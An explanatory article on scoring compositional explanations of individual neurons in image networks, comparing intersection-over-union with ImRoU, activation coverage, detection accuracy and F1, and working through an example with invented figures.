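# Metrics for compositional explanations of neurons beyond intersection-over-union

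## What is a compositional explanation of a neuron?

A compositional explanation is a logical formula of named concepts that describes what a single neuron in a neural network responds to. For example, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) gives the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for neuron 483 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 network trained to classify photographs of places. The formula means that the neuron is active on the parts of images that show water or a river and are not blue.

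Compositional explanations are formulas used in interpretability research, which examines the internal parts of neural networks to find out what the networks have learned. A computer search tries many formulas and keeps the one that best matches the neuron's activity. Researchers usually measure this match with a score called intersection-over-union (IoU), and they commonly use it both to choose the formula and to grade it. Since 2021 they have proposed several other scores. Like IoU, nearly all of these compare the pixels on which the neuron is active with the pixels on which the formula is true.

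### The activation mask

A convolutional neuron applies one small filter at every position of its input. Its response to an image is a grid of numbers, called the activation map, with high values where the input matches the filter. In late layers this grid is much coarser than the image, often only a few cells in each direction. Researchers enlarge it to the image's size so they can compare it with concepts outlined on the image. They use bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. The enlarged map has blurred borders, so even a neuron that responds only to rivers will rarely match the outline of a river exactly.

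The next step is to decide, for each pixel, whether the neuron counts as active. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set the rule that most later work kept. It runs the network on a probing dataset, a collection of annotated images used to compare a neuron's activations with concepts. For each neuron, it finds the threshold T that the activation a exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images, or P(a > T) = 0.005. The pixels where a exceeds T form the neuron's activation mask, M. Because a neuron's threshold is the same for every image, the mask can fill a large part of one image and be empty in most others.

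The activation range is the interval of activation values that the explanation is meant to cover. Traditionally it runs from T upwards, though some later studies also explain weaker activations.

### Concept masks and formulas

Finding the second set of pixels requires a record of where each concept appears in each image. Bau and colleagues built such a record, called Broden, by combining five existing collections of images annotated with objects, their parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most annotations mark exact pixels, but a texture or a scene such as "street" applies to the whole image. One pixel can belong to several concepts. A black pixel on a cat's front leg, for example, counts as cat, leg and black. Mu and Andreas used the part of Broden that comes from the ADE20K scene collection, with 1,105 concepts. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy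 for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, used the same collection and report that it contains 22,210 images.

People drew most of these annotations by hand, which is expensive and limits explanations to the concepts somebody chose to annotate. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaced the human annotators with a segmentation model, a network that marks the image regions that match whatever words the user supplies. For the strongest activations of a ResNet-18, the resulting formulas reached an average IoU of 0.079, compared with 0.070 with human annotations.

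Whatever its origin, a concept mask holds a 1 for every pixel that shows the concept and a 0 for every other pixel. The logical connectives then become simple operations on masks:

- OR keeps the pixels that lie in either mask.
- AND keeps only the pixels that lie in both.
- AND NOT takes the first mask and removes the pixels that the second also covers.

The label is the formula offered as the explanation, and the label mask, S, is the set of pixels where the formula is true. A single concept is a label of length 1, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" has length 3.

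These operations work pixel by pixel. "River AND NOT blue" covers the non-blue pixels of rivers, even in images with a blue sky. "Flower AND NOT dining room" excludes every flower in every picture of a dining room, because a scene concept covers the whole image. If two concepts never share a pixel, AND produces an empty mask and AND NOT changes nothing, so "cat AND NOT dog" can have the same mask as "cat". La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) note in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that most pairs of concepts never share a pixel.

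### Network Dissection and the IoU formula

Network Dissection gives each neuron the single concept that fits it best. For every image x, the method counts the pixels that lie in both the activation mask and the label mask, and the pixels that lie in at least one of them. It adds up each count over the dataset and divides the first total by the second:

IoU(L) = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ S(x, L)| / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ S(x, L)|

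L is the label, and the vertical bars stand for the number of pixels. The score is 1 if the two masks are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, write the same quantity as the probability that the concept is present and the neuron is active, divided by the probability that at least one of these is true.

Bau and colleagues sum over all images before they divide, so an image with a wide river counts more than an image with a narrow one. They also leave out images that have no annotation in the concept's category, because a missing annotation does not always mean that the concept is absent. Some of Broden's source collections, for instance, have no texture annotations.

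The method computes this score for every concept and assigns the neuron the concept with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues call the neuron a detector of that concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This cut-off is a convention, and they report that other values change the number of detectors in each network but leave the ranking of the networks stable.

Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement. Raters looked at 15 images with the neuron's most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. For interpretable neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the weak first-layer result to Broden, which has too few colours and textures to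 describe what neurons there respond to. A neuron can therefore have a low IoU because the dataset lacks the right concept or because the neuron has no clear meaning.

### The search for formulas

A single concept can also mislead. Network Dissection labels neuron 106 of ResNet-18 "bullring", but the longer formulas that Mu and Andreas found for it list pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds. Their method keeps the masks and the IoU of Network Dissection and widens the choice of labels from concepts to formulas. It uses beam search, a procedure that extends only the most promising candidates at each step:

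1. Compute the IoU of every single concept and keep the best few. Mu and Andreas kept ten; later studies often keep five.
2. Join each formula in this set, the beam, to every concept with each of the connectives, and compute the IoU of every result.
3. Keep the best few again, and repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.
4. Return the formula with the highest IoU.

For neuron 483, the concept "water" alone had an IoU of 0.14, and "river" alone had 0.08. The formula "water OR river" scored 0.15, and adding "AND NOT blue" raised the score to 0.16. With a maximum length of one concept, the procedure is the same as Network Dissection. Mu and Andreas used formulas of up to ten concepts in their main analysis and a length of three in their illustrations. A length of three has since become the usual setting.

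A formula with several ORs may describe one idea or several. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand and judged that 88 of them had learned a meaningful combination. In 50 of these, the words were related in meaning, as in "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower". In 28, the concepts were related only in appearance. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems to describe vertical rails, which the dataset does not annotate. The other ten narrowed a concept with AND NOT. The remaining 40 neurons, 31% of the sample, fired for at least some unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity.

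Beam search examines only a tiny fraction of the possible formulas. Three connectives and the 1,198 concepts in Broden give about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, according to the counting rule in La Rosa and Gilpin's 2026 paper. An ordinary beam search that keeps five formulas computes the IoU of about 54,000 of them. It builds each formula from left to right and cannot revise an earlier choice, so it may miss the best formula.

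La Rosa and Gilpin wrote an algorithm that provably finds the formula with the highest IoU, and compared its results with those of beam search. The the two methods' results differed for 9% of the explanations in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, a deeper classifier. Beam search's IoU was only slightly lower. Where the results differed in ResNet-18, it averaged 0.073, compared with 0.077 for the optimal formulas. However, the formulas can differ more in meaning than in score. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron is inactive on ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no picture of a ball pit in a dining room, so nothing supports that reading. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which covers exactly the same pixels, so any score that depends only on the masks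 is the same for both formulas.

### Completeness and faithfulness

A compositional explanation is a claim that the regions where a neuron is active coincide with the regions where a formula is true. CLIP-Dissect, by contrast, reduces each activation map to one number per image and selects the concept most closely correlated with those numbers. La Rosa and Gilpin found that CLIP-Dissect returns "inn", a label for the whole indoor scene, for a neuron that the compositional method associates with tables or chairs in a dining room.

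The quality of such an explanation depends on its completeness and its faithfulness. Completeness is how much of the neuron's behaviour the explanation accounts for. Within one activation range, this means how much of the activity the label captures. Across all ranges, it means whether the neuron's weaker activations are explained too. Faithfulness is whether the explanation correctly describes both where the neuron fires and what makes it fire. An explanation can be right about where a neuron fires but wrong about why. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that fires on images of planes, which may respond to planes as such or only to planes in the sky.

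These are working definitions, and usage in the literature is not settled. La Rosa and colleagues describe earlier compositional explanations as "lacking completeness" because they cover only the highest activations, so they mean completeness across activation ranges. Oikarinen and colleagues define evaluation as measuring how faithfully an explanation describes the neuron, meaning how well the two match overall. In their sense, a correct explanation that covers a small part of the neuron's activity would be less faithful, whereas the definitions above call it incomplete. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) likewise describe the move to formulas with a higher IoU as a gain in faithfulness.

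The division of faithfulness into two parts has a precedent in work on language models. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used observation to test whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to a concept and on no others. They used intervention to test whether the neuron is a causal mediator of the concept, meaning that the concept affects what the model does through that neuron. This second test goes beyond what makes a neuron fire to include its effect on the rest of the network. Huang and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, a smaller model. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

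### A worked example

An example with round numbers makes it easier to compare the scores. The neuron and all the figures are invented. The probing dataset has 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, ten million pixels in total. The neuron's activation mask covers 50,000 of them, which is 0.5%, and these pixels lie in 100 images. There are three candidate labels:

| Label | Pixels in the label mask | Images containing the label | Pixels in both masks | Images where the masks overlap | IoU |
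|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: river | 40,000 | 40 | 16,000 | 36 | 0.216 |
| B: river OR fountain | 50,000 | 80 | 19,000 | 52 | 0.235 |
| C: river OR lake OR sea | 300,000 | 120 | 40,000 | 84 | 0.129 |

To count the pixels in at least one mask, we add the sizes of the two masks and subtract their overlap, which the sum counts twice. For label A this is 50,000 + 40,000 − 16,000 = 74,000, so the IoU is 16,000 / 74,000 = 0.216. For label B it is 50,000 + 50,000 − 19,000 = 81,000, so the IoU is 19,000 / 81,000 = 0.235. For label C it is 50,000 + 300,000 − 40,000 = 310,000, so the IoU is 40,000 / 310,000 = 0.129. These calculations don't use the image counts. All three labels pass the cut-off of 0.04 that Bau and colleagues set for a detector, and a search that maximises IoU would choose label B.

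## Why is IoU alone not enough?

In the worked example, the IoU score of 0.235 is used both to select "river OR fountain" and as evidence that the explanation is good. This is one reason not to rely on IoU alone. Other reasons involve how little an extra concept has to contribute, the sizes of the two masks, and the search itself.

### One score for choosing and grading

Allowing longer formulas can raise a neuron's best IoU or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. For example, the formulas of up to three concepts include all those of up to two, so the best of the shorter formulas is still available. The same is true of beam search if it returns the best formula it found at any length, because a longer run begins by repeating the shorter one.

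When IoU rises with formula length, the explanation is only sometimes better. Mu and Andreas found such a rise in average IoU and took it as a sign of better explanations. This holds for neuron 106, the "bullring" neuron that turned out to respond to sports grounds, whose IoU rose from 0.05 with one concept to 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. But a neuron with no coherent meaning can show a similar rise. La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially. In their test on ResNet-18, average IoU was 0.05 for single concepts and 0.08 for three-concept formulas, a difference they attribute to length.

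La Rosa and Gilpin point out that without a limit on formula length, the optimal algorithm's upper bound on IoU would approach 1. Real formulas fall short of that because they can't distinguish between pixels annotated with exactly the same concepts. Still, a very long formula could come close to the activation mask by listing whatever the images happen to show there, and nobody would learn much from reading it. Comparing two methods by IoU is therefore fair only if both use the same maximum length and the same concepts.

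Another source of bias is that the standard procedure scores a formula on the same images used to find it. An ordinary beam search computes tens of thousands of scores for each neuron and reports the formula with the highest, so part of that formula's lead may come from coincidences in the probing dataset. Scoring it on images not used in the search would help measure how large that part is.

### How little an extra concept has to contribute

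La Rosa and Gilpin rewrite IoU in a form that makes the effect of each connective easier to see. They divide the label mask into the pixels inside the activation mask, I, and the pixels outside it, E for "extras":

IoU = I / (|M| + E)

The size of the activation mask, |M|, does not depend on the label. OR never removes a pixel from the label mask, so it cannot decrease I or E.

Suppose that "OR concept" adds n new pixels to the label mask, and that a share p of them lies inside the activation mask. The overlap grows by pn. The union, which we can call U, grows by only (1 − p)n, because it already includes every pixel of the activation mask. The new score is

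(I + pn) / (U + (1 − p)n)

This is higher than I / U when pU is greater than (1 − p)I. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)U gives p / (1 − p) > IoU, which is the same as

p > IoU / (1 + IoU)

A new concept raises IoU if the neuron is active on more than IoU / (1 + IoU) of the pixels that the concept adds, regardless of how many it adds. At an IoU of 0.08, the average La Rosa and colleagues found for three-concept formulas, this threshold is 0.08 / 1.08, or 7.4%. The score therefore rises even if the neuron is inactive on 92% of the added pixels.

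In the worked example, "river" has an IoU of 0.216, so adding a term raises the IoU only if more than 17.8% of the new pixels are active. Adding "OR fountain" brings in 10,000 new pixels, of which 3,000 (30%) are active, and the IoU rises to 0.235. Adding "OR lake OR sea" instead brings in 260,000 new pixels, of which only 24,000 (9.2%) are active, and the IoU falls to 0.129. The threshold is lower when the current explanation has a lower IoU, so the same 9.2% would have raised the score if the first label had started at 0.08.

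The threshold is low, but an unrelated concept will not usually reach it. The neuron is active on 0.5% of all pixels, so an unrelated concept should have about 0.5% of its pixels inside the activation mask, and the 7.4% threshold is about fifteen times that. Concepts that wrongly pass are more likely to be indirectly related to the neuron. For example, a riverbank lies next to the water, so the blurred borders of the enlarged activation map will cover part of it. With more than a thousand concepts to try, the search has many chances to find one like this. La Rosa and colleagues observe that most of the formulas they obtained join concepts with OR. A low threshold for OR would produce this pattern, but so would neurons that respond to several things.

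The same threshold applies in reverse to AND NOT. Removing pixels from the label raises the IoU when the neuron is active on a share of them below IoU / (1 + IoU). In Mu and Andreas's example, adding "AND NOT blue" to "water OR river" raised the IoU from 0.15 to 0.16, so the neuron was active on fewer than about 13% of the blue water pixels that the formula excludes. Adding "AND NOT blue" would still raise the IoU if the neuron were active on one in ten of those pixels, which is twenty times its average rate, though a reader could easily take "NOT blue" to mean that the neuron ignores blue water.

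### The limits that mask sizes impose

The overlap of two masks cannot be larger than the smaller mask, and their union cannot be smaller than the larger one. IoU therefore has a ceiling:

IoU ≤ size of the smaller mask / size of the larger mask

The upper limit on IoU matters most for scenes, because a scene annotation covers the whole image. Suppose a neuron's activation mask has 50,000 pixels and a scene fills 50 of the 1,000 images, or 500,000 pixels. The IoU cannot exceed 50,000 / 500,000 = 0.10. If the neuron fires in all 50 of those images and in no others, we could predict from the scene label exactly which images activate it, but the IoU would still be 0.10.

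This low score is partly justified. The label, read pixel by pixel, implies that the neuron is active across the whole image, but its activation covers only a tenth of the image. The score also reflects how the annotators recorded the concept, since they marked the whole image because a scene has no outline.

The ceiling also makes it hard to compare labels of different sizes. In the worked example, "river" scored 0.216 out of a possible 0.80, while "river OR lake OR sea" scored 0.129 out of a possible 0.167. The label with the lowest IoU comes closest to the best score possible for its size.

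A label's size can also inflate its score. If a label is true everywhere, its IoU equals the share of the data on which the neuron is active. For the top 0.5% of activations this is a harmless 0.005, but it grows as the activation range widens. Mu and Andreas also explained neurons in a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. Of the four neurons they used as illustrations, the one with the highest IoU (0.586, compared with 0.118 to 0.239 for the others) has the least informative explanation. Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. Most sentence pairs probably meet that condition, and Mu and Andreas list the neuron's meaning as unclear.

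### Subtracting the overlap expected by chance

Scene labels often get the highest IoU even though the IoU they can reach is limited. La Rosa and colleagues found that most of the single-concept labels in ResNet-18 were scenes, and that they overlapped only sparsely with the activations. A scene mask contains every active pixel in its images, regardless of position, so the label gains overlap without matching any particular location.

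Harth proposed a score in 2022 that reduces this advantage. It is called ImRoU, for "intersection minus random intersection over union". If the label's pixels were scattered at random over an image of N pixels, their expected overlap with the activation mask would be |M| × |S| / N. ImRoU subtracts a multiple r of this amount from the real overlap. In the notation used for IoU above:

ImRoU(L) = Σₓ ( |M(x) ∩ S(x, L)| − r × |M(x)| × |S(x, L)| / N ) / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ S(x, L)|

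Harth then divides the result by the highest value that any label could reach for the neuron, and sets r to 0.75.

For a scene, S covers all N pixels of the image, so the expected overlap is |M|, which equals the real overlap. With r = 1, every scene label would score zero whatever the neuron did. With r = 0.75, a scene keeps a quarter of its IoU before the final division. A label with a precise location loses much less. In the worked example, if we spread the "river" pixels evenly over their images, the expected overlap is 50 pixels in each of the 36 images where the masks overlap, or 1,800 in total. Subtracting three quarters of that from the real overlap of 16,000 lowers the score from 0.216 to 0.198.

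Maximising ImRoU instead of IoU greatly changes which formulas the search selects. Among the three-concept formulas for the 512 neurons in the last layer of ResNet-18, 118 consisted entirely of scenes when the search maximised IoU, and only 5 did when it maximised ImRoU.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the neuron. ImRoU lowers the scores of scenes even further, so it is a poor choice for a neuron that really responds to a kind of place. The value of r also controls how strongly the score favours objects over scenes, and no measurement determines that value.

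### When the search misses the best formula

A low IoU can also come from a search that missed a better formula. La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal algorithm, published in November 2025, revealed such misses in all three networks described above. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, they add a fourth network, the vision transformer EfficientViT, in which beam search returned a different formula from the optimal algorithm for 26% of the neurons. When they tested a broader range of high activations than the top 0.5% in DenseNet-161, beam search missed the optimal formula for 33% of the neurons.

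For the neurons on which the two methods differed, the average scores were close in each of the first three networks:

| Network | Neurons with a different formula | IoU with beam search | Optimal IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Averaged over all neurons, including those where beam search and optimal search agreed, optimal search raises IoU by about 0.001 or less. An imperfect search therefore cannot explain why IoU scores are so low in general. But it can change whether a single neuron counts as a detector, because many scores lie close to the 0.04 that Bau and colleagues require. In one case, beam search returned "(table OR sink) AND white" with an IoU of 0.036. The optimal formula, "(white AND table) OR sink", combines the same three concepts but reaches 0.040, and it no longer requires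 the sink to be white.

Such errors arise because beam search ranks every unfinished formula by its own IoU. It could have found the better formula here only by keeping "table AND white" among its five best two-concept formulas, and five others presumably scored higher. Formulas with AND are especially likely to be dropped, because AND can only shrink the label mask, and the benefit may not appear until a later concept is added. Where the methods differed, the optimal formula contained different concepts altogether in 76% of cases in ResNet-18 and 93% in AlexNet, and La Rosa and Gilpin report that these cases often involve AND or AND NOT.

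Checking a formula in this way is now practical for individual neurons. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that trying every formula would take about 400 million hours per neuron. Their algorithm takes about 96 minutes for a neuron in ResNet-18 on one graphics card, so the layer's 512 neurons would take 34 days. An ordinary beam search takes roughly as long, but the fastest versions take about two minutes per neuron. The algorithm is slowest for neurons with an IoU below 0.04, where many formulas have similar scores. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest using beam search for those neurons, and they consider the exact optimum uninteresting when no formula fits well.

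"Optimal" here means the highest IoU among formulas built by adding one concept at a time, up to the maximum length. A better search corrects search errors, but it still maximises IoU, so it accepts an extra concept at the same 7.4% threshold.

### Why researchers keep IoU

Despite these problems, IoU gives a low score both to labels that are too broad and to labels that are too narrow, which many alternatives fail to do. If we measured only how much of the label mask is active, a label in the worked example for one pond of 100 pixels, all of them active, would get a perfect score, although it leaves 49,900 active pixels unexplained. Its IoU is 0.002. If we measured only how much of the activation mask the label captures, a label true of every pixel in the dataset would get a perfect score, but its IoU is 0.005. IoU also passes basic tests that Oikarinen and colleagues devised for such scores.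 La Rosa and colleagues keep it among the six scores they recommend reading together, because each has a weakness when used alone.

IoU combines both errors in one number, so it doesn't show which error occurred. For an activation mask of 50,000 pixels, a label of 500,000 pixels that contains the whole mask has an IoU of 0.10, because nine tenths of the label covers pixels the neuron does not respond to. A label of 5,000 pixels that lies entirely inside the mask also has an IoU of 0.10, because it misses nine tenths of the mask.

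## How do precision and recall divide what IoU measures?

A label can get a low IoU because it is too broad or too narrow, and precision and recall distinguish these cases. Both use the same overlap as IoU, but each divides it by the size of one mask instead of the size of the union.

Activation coverage is the share of the activation mask that lies inside the label mask. La Rosa and colleagues proposed it in 2023:

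ActCov(L) = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ S(x, L)| / Σₓ |M(x)|

Detection accuracy is the share of the label mask that lies inside the activation mask:

DetAcc(L) = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ S(x, L)| / Σₓ |S(x, L)|

La Rosa and colleagues took the name "detection accuracy" from a 2021 score by Makinwa and colleagues that counts images instead of pixels. Of the two labels with an IoU of 0.10 described above, the one that contains the whole activation mask has an activation coverage of 1 and a detection accuracy of 0.10. These values are reversed for the label that lies inside the mask.

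Activation coverage measures completeness within one activation range. Detection accuracy measures one part of faithfulness, namely whether the neuron fires where the formula is true. Neither score shows what makes the neuron fire, because both only compare where it fires with where the formula is true.

Detection accuracy also differs from ordinary accuracy, which is the share of all pixels where label and neuron agree. Ordinary accuracy is of little use for a neuron that is active on 0.5% of pixels, because a label that is true nowhere would agree with the neuron on 99.5% of pixels, more than any label in the worked example. Detection accuracy avoids this problem by counting only pixels where the label is true.

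The three labels of the worked example score as follows:

| Label | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: river | 16,000 / 50,000 = 0.32 | 16,000 / 40,000 = 0.40 | 0.216 |
| B: river OR fountain | 19,000 / 50,000 = 0.38 | 19,000 / 50,000 = 0.38 | 0.235 |
| C: river OR lake OR sea | 40,000 / 50,000 = 0.80 | 40,000 / 300,000 = 0.13 | 0.129 |

Label C has the highest activation coverage, label A the highest detection accuracy and label B the highest IoU. The size of the label explains most of this. Activation coverage has no penalty for inactive pixels inside the label, so it favours large labels. Detection accuracy has no penalty for active pixels outside the label, so it favours small labels confined to places where the neuron fires reliably. The ratio of the two scores depends only on the sizes of the masks:

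ActCov / DetAcc = |S| / |M|

Label C is six times as large as the activation mask, so its activation coverage is six times its detection accuracy. Even if the label covered every active pixel, its detection accuracy would be only 50,000 / 300,000 = 0.167. Low detection accuracy for a large label therefore results partly from explaining only the top 0.5% of activations.

### How the two scores combine into IoU

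IoU is the overlap, I, divided by the union, and the union is |M| + |S| − I. Turning the fraction upside down gives

1 / IoU = (|M| + |S| − I) / I = |M| / I + |S| / I − 1

The first term on the right is the reciprocal of activation coverage, and the second is the reciprocal of detection accuracy. Therefore

1 / IoU = 1 / ActCov + 1 / DetAcc − 1

For label A, 1 / IoU is 1 / 0.32 + 1 / 0.40 − 1 = 4.625, so the IoU is 1 / 4.625 ≈ 0.216, as found before.

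IoU therefore never exceeds either score. Detection accuracy is at most 1, so its reciprocal is at least 1, and 1 / IoU is at least 1 / ActCov. The same argument works with the scores exchanged. IoU equals one score only when the other is 1.

IoU also stays close to the smaller score, always between half of it and its full value. Label C has an activation coverage of 0.80, a detection accuracy of 0.133 and an IoU of 0.129. Raising its coverage to 1 at the same accuracy would increase the IoU only to 0.133. An IoU of 0.08 means the smaller score is between 0.08 and 0.15, but the larger could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1. A neuron reaches the IoU of 0.04 that Bau and colleagues require for a detector if both scores are 1/13, or about 0.077. The label then misses twelve thirteenths of the neuron's activity, and the neuron is inactive on twelve thirteenths of the label.

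The equation holds for one neuron and one label, but averages over many neurons follow it only loosely. La Rosa and colleagues give these averages for the top 0.5% of activations in ResNet-18:

| Labels | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU | IoU calculated from the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single concepts | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.078 |
| Formulas of up to three concepts | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.089 |

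The gap between the last two columns is larger for single concepts, which suggests that many single-concept labels are high on one score and low on the other. Such labels have a low IoU even though they raise one of the averages. Longer formulas raise average IoU by 0.03 but average activation coverage by only 0.01. So the typical three-concept formula captures hardly more of the neuron's activity than the typical single concept, and much of its higher IoU probably comes from a better balance between the two scores.

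### The relation to the F1 score

Researchers who work with classifiers usually combine two such scores in another way, through their harmonic mean, called F1. Its reciprocal is the average of the two reciprocals:

1 / F1 = (1 / ActCov + 1 / DetAcc) / 2

Replacing the sum of reciprocals in the equation for IoU with 2 / F1 gives 1 / IoU = 2 / F1 − 1, or

IoU = F1 / (2 − F1)

IoU rises whenever F1 rises, so the two scores rank explanations identically. In the worked example, F1 is 0.356 for label A, 0.380 for label B and 0.229 for label C, which puts the labels in the same order as IoU does. Oikarinen and colleagues prove this relation and report the two scores in a single row when they compare how well different metrics rank explanations.

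F1 is higher than IoU for the same explanation, and almost twice as high when both are low. An IoU of 0.08, for example, corresponds to an F1 of 0.148. If one paper reports F1 and another reports IoU, the scores have to be converted to the same metric before they can show which explanations fit better.

Switching from IoU to F1 can also reverse the ranking of two methods whose average scores are similar. Suppose one method produces explanations for two neurons with IoUs of 0.10 and 0.50, and another method reaches 0.28 for both. The first method has the higher average IoU, 0.30 against 0.28, but the second has the higher average F1, 0.44 against 0.42, because F1 rises faster with IoU when IoU is low.

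### What each connective does to the scores

OR can only enlarge the label mask, while AND and AND NOT can only shrink it. La Rosa and Gilpin point out that AND removes every pixel that has only one annotation, but AND NOT keeps those pixels if their annotation is the first concept.

Suppose OR adds n new pixels to the label, and the neuron is active on a share p of them. Activation coverage rises by pn / |M|, so it never falls. The new detection accuracy is (I + pn) / (|S| + n). This is the average of the old accuracy and p, weighted by pixel count, so it rises only if p is higher than the old accuracy.

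IoU rises when p exceeds IoU / (1 + IoU), which is half of F1. This threshold is always below the current detection accuracy because IoU never exceeds detection accuracy. A concept whose p falls between the threshold and the current detection accuracy therefore raises IoU but lowers detection accuracy.

For "river", the two limits are 17.8% and 40%. The 30% for "OR fountain" lies between them, so adding the term raises IoU and activation coverage but lowers detection accuracy from 0.40 to 0.38. For a three-concept formula with the average scores that La Rosa and colleagues found, the limits would be 7.4% and 18%. A search that maximises IoU would accept any further concept in that range, even though the neuron responds to it less reliably than to the rest of the formula.

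AND and AND NOT instead remove pixels from the label. This lowers activation coverage if any of the removed pixels are active and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Detection accuracy rises if the neuron is active on a smaller share of the removed pixels than of the label as a whole. Suppose 10,000 of the river pixels are blue and the neuron is active on 2,500 of them, or 25%. "River AND NOT blue" then has 30,000 pixels, of which 13,500 are active. Detection accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.45, activation coverage falls from 0.32 to 0.27, and IoU falls from 0.216 to 0.203. A search that maximises IoU would reject this formula, even though the formula predicts the neuron's activity more reliably than "river" does.

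| Connective | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Never falls | Rises if the active share of the added pixels is above DetAcc | Rises if that share is above IoU / (1 + IoU) |
| AND, AND NOT | Never rises | Rises if the active share of the removed pixels is below DetAcc | Rises if that share is below IoU / (1 + IoU) |

These rules let readers draw conclusions from published IoU scores alone. An OR that raises IoU must also raise activation coverage. An AND or AND NOT that raises IoU must also raise detection accuracy, because the pixels it removes are active at a rate below both limits. For Mu and Andreas's neuron 483, adding "AND NOT blue" raised IoU, so it must also have raised detection accuracy, but it did not raise activation coverage.

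A formula's detection accuracy is an average over pixels, so it can still hide a weak term. "River OR fountain" scores 0.38 because rivers supply four fifths of its pixels, but the neuron is active on only 30% of the pixels that fountains add. Calculating detection accuracy separately for each concept would reveal the difference.

### Which score is precision and which is recall?

In statistics, precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that the predictions find. Applying these terms to neurons requires a decision about what predicts what. If the label predicts the neuron, detection accuracy is precision and activation coverage is recall. If the neuron is a detector that predicts whether the concept is present, the names swap:

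| Score | As a probability | Name if the label predicts the neuron | Name if the neuron detects the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation coverage | P(label given neuron active) | Recall | Precision |
| Detection accuracy | P(neuron active given label) | Precision | Recall |

Oikarinen and colleagues use the names in the third column. They call this view "simulation" and the opposite view "classification", and describe the choice as arbitrary. IoU and F1 are the same in both views because swapping the two masks does not change either score.

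Huang and colleagues also treat an explanation as a prediction of when the neuron activates. Precision falls when the neuron doesn't activate on a text that the explanation covers, and recall falls when the neuron activates on a text that the explanation doesn't cover. In their invented example, a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". If half of the texts used to test the explanation contain "2001", its precision is 0.50. For GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL, they measured an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50.

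Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use the opposite convention in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a language model's neurons whether a text has some feature, such as being in French. When a probe uses a single neuron, that neuron is the detector. High recall with low precision then suggests that the neuron represents something more general than the feature or responds to several unrelated things. Low recall with high precision suggests that it represents something more specific.

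They found both patterns in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One neuron activated on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles, so as a detector of passive verbs it has high recall and low precision. Another activated on most verbs but not on passive ones, so as a detector of verbs it has low recall and high precision. Under Huang and colleagues' convention, the label "passive verb" would instead have high precision and low recall for the first neuron. A reader who assumed the wrong convention would conclude that this neuron is more specific than the label, when it is more general.

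For this reason, the names activation coverage and detection accuracy are safer. The terms precision and recall below follow Oikarinen and colleagues. Detection accuracy measures how much of the concept the neuron detects. Its name adds to the confusion because it comes from viewing the neuron as a detector, and in that view the metric is recall.

The choice of dataset also affects the two probabilities differently. Suppose the probing dataset in the worked example contained twice as many river pixels, the neuron were active on the same 40% of them, and its threshold and all other pixels stayed the same. The detection accuracy of "river" would remain 0.40, but its activation coverage would rise from 0.32 to 32,000 / 66,000 = 0.48 and its IoU from 0.216 to 0.281, even though the neuron had not changed. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar effect in a neuron that seemed to detect the titles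 of research papers. Its F1 was above 0.95 when paper titles were compared with other text, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations in raw counts. The rest were section titles, which were too rare in the other text to affect the score much.

### How a useless label can get a perfect score

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the weaknesses of precision and recall with a neuron that responds to pets. The dataset has six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. Scored on whole pictures instead of pixels, "animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67. Even "cat" has a precision of 1, though it fits only one of the three pictures that activate the neuron. The correct label, "pet", is the only one of the four that scores 1 on both, and therefore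 the only one with an IoU of 1.

Much worse labels than these can still get a perfect score on one metric. Of the two extreme labels mentioned earlier, the one that is true of every pixel has an activation coverage of 1 for any neuron, and the one for a single pond has a detection accuracy of 1.

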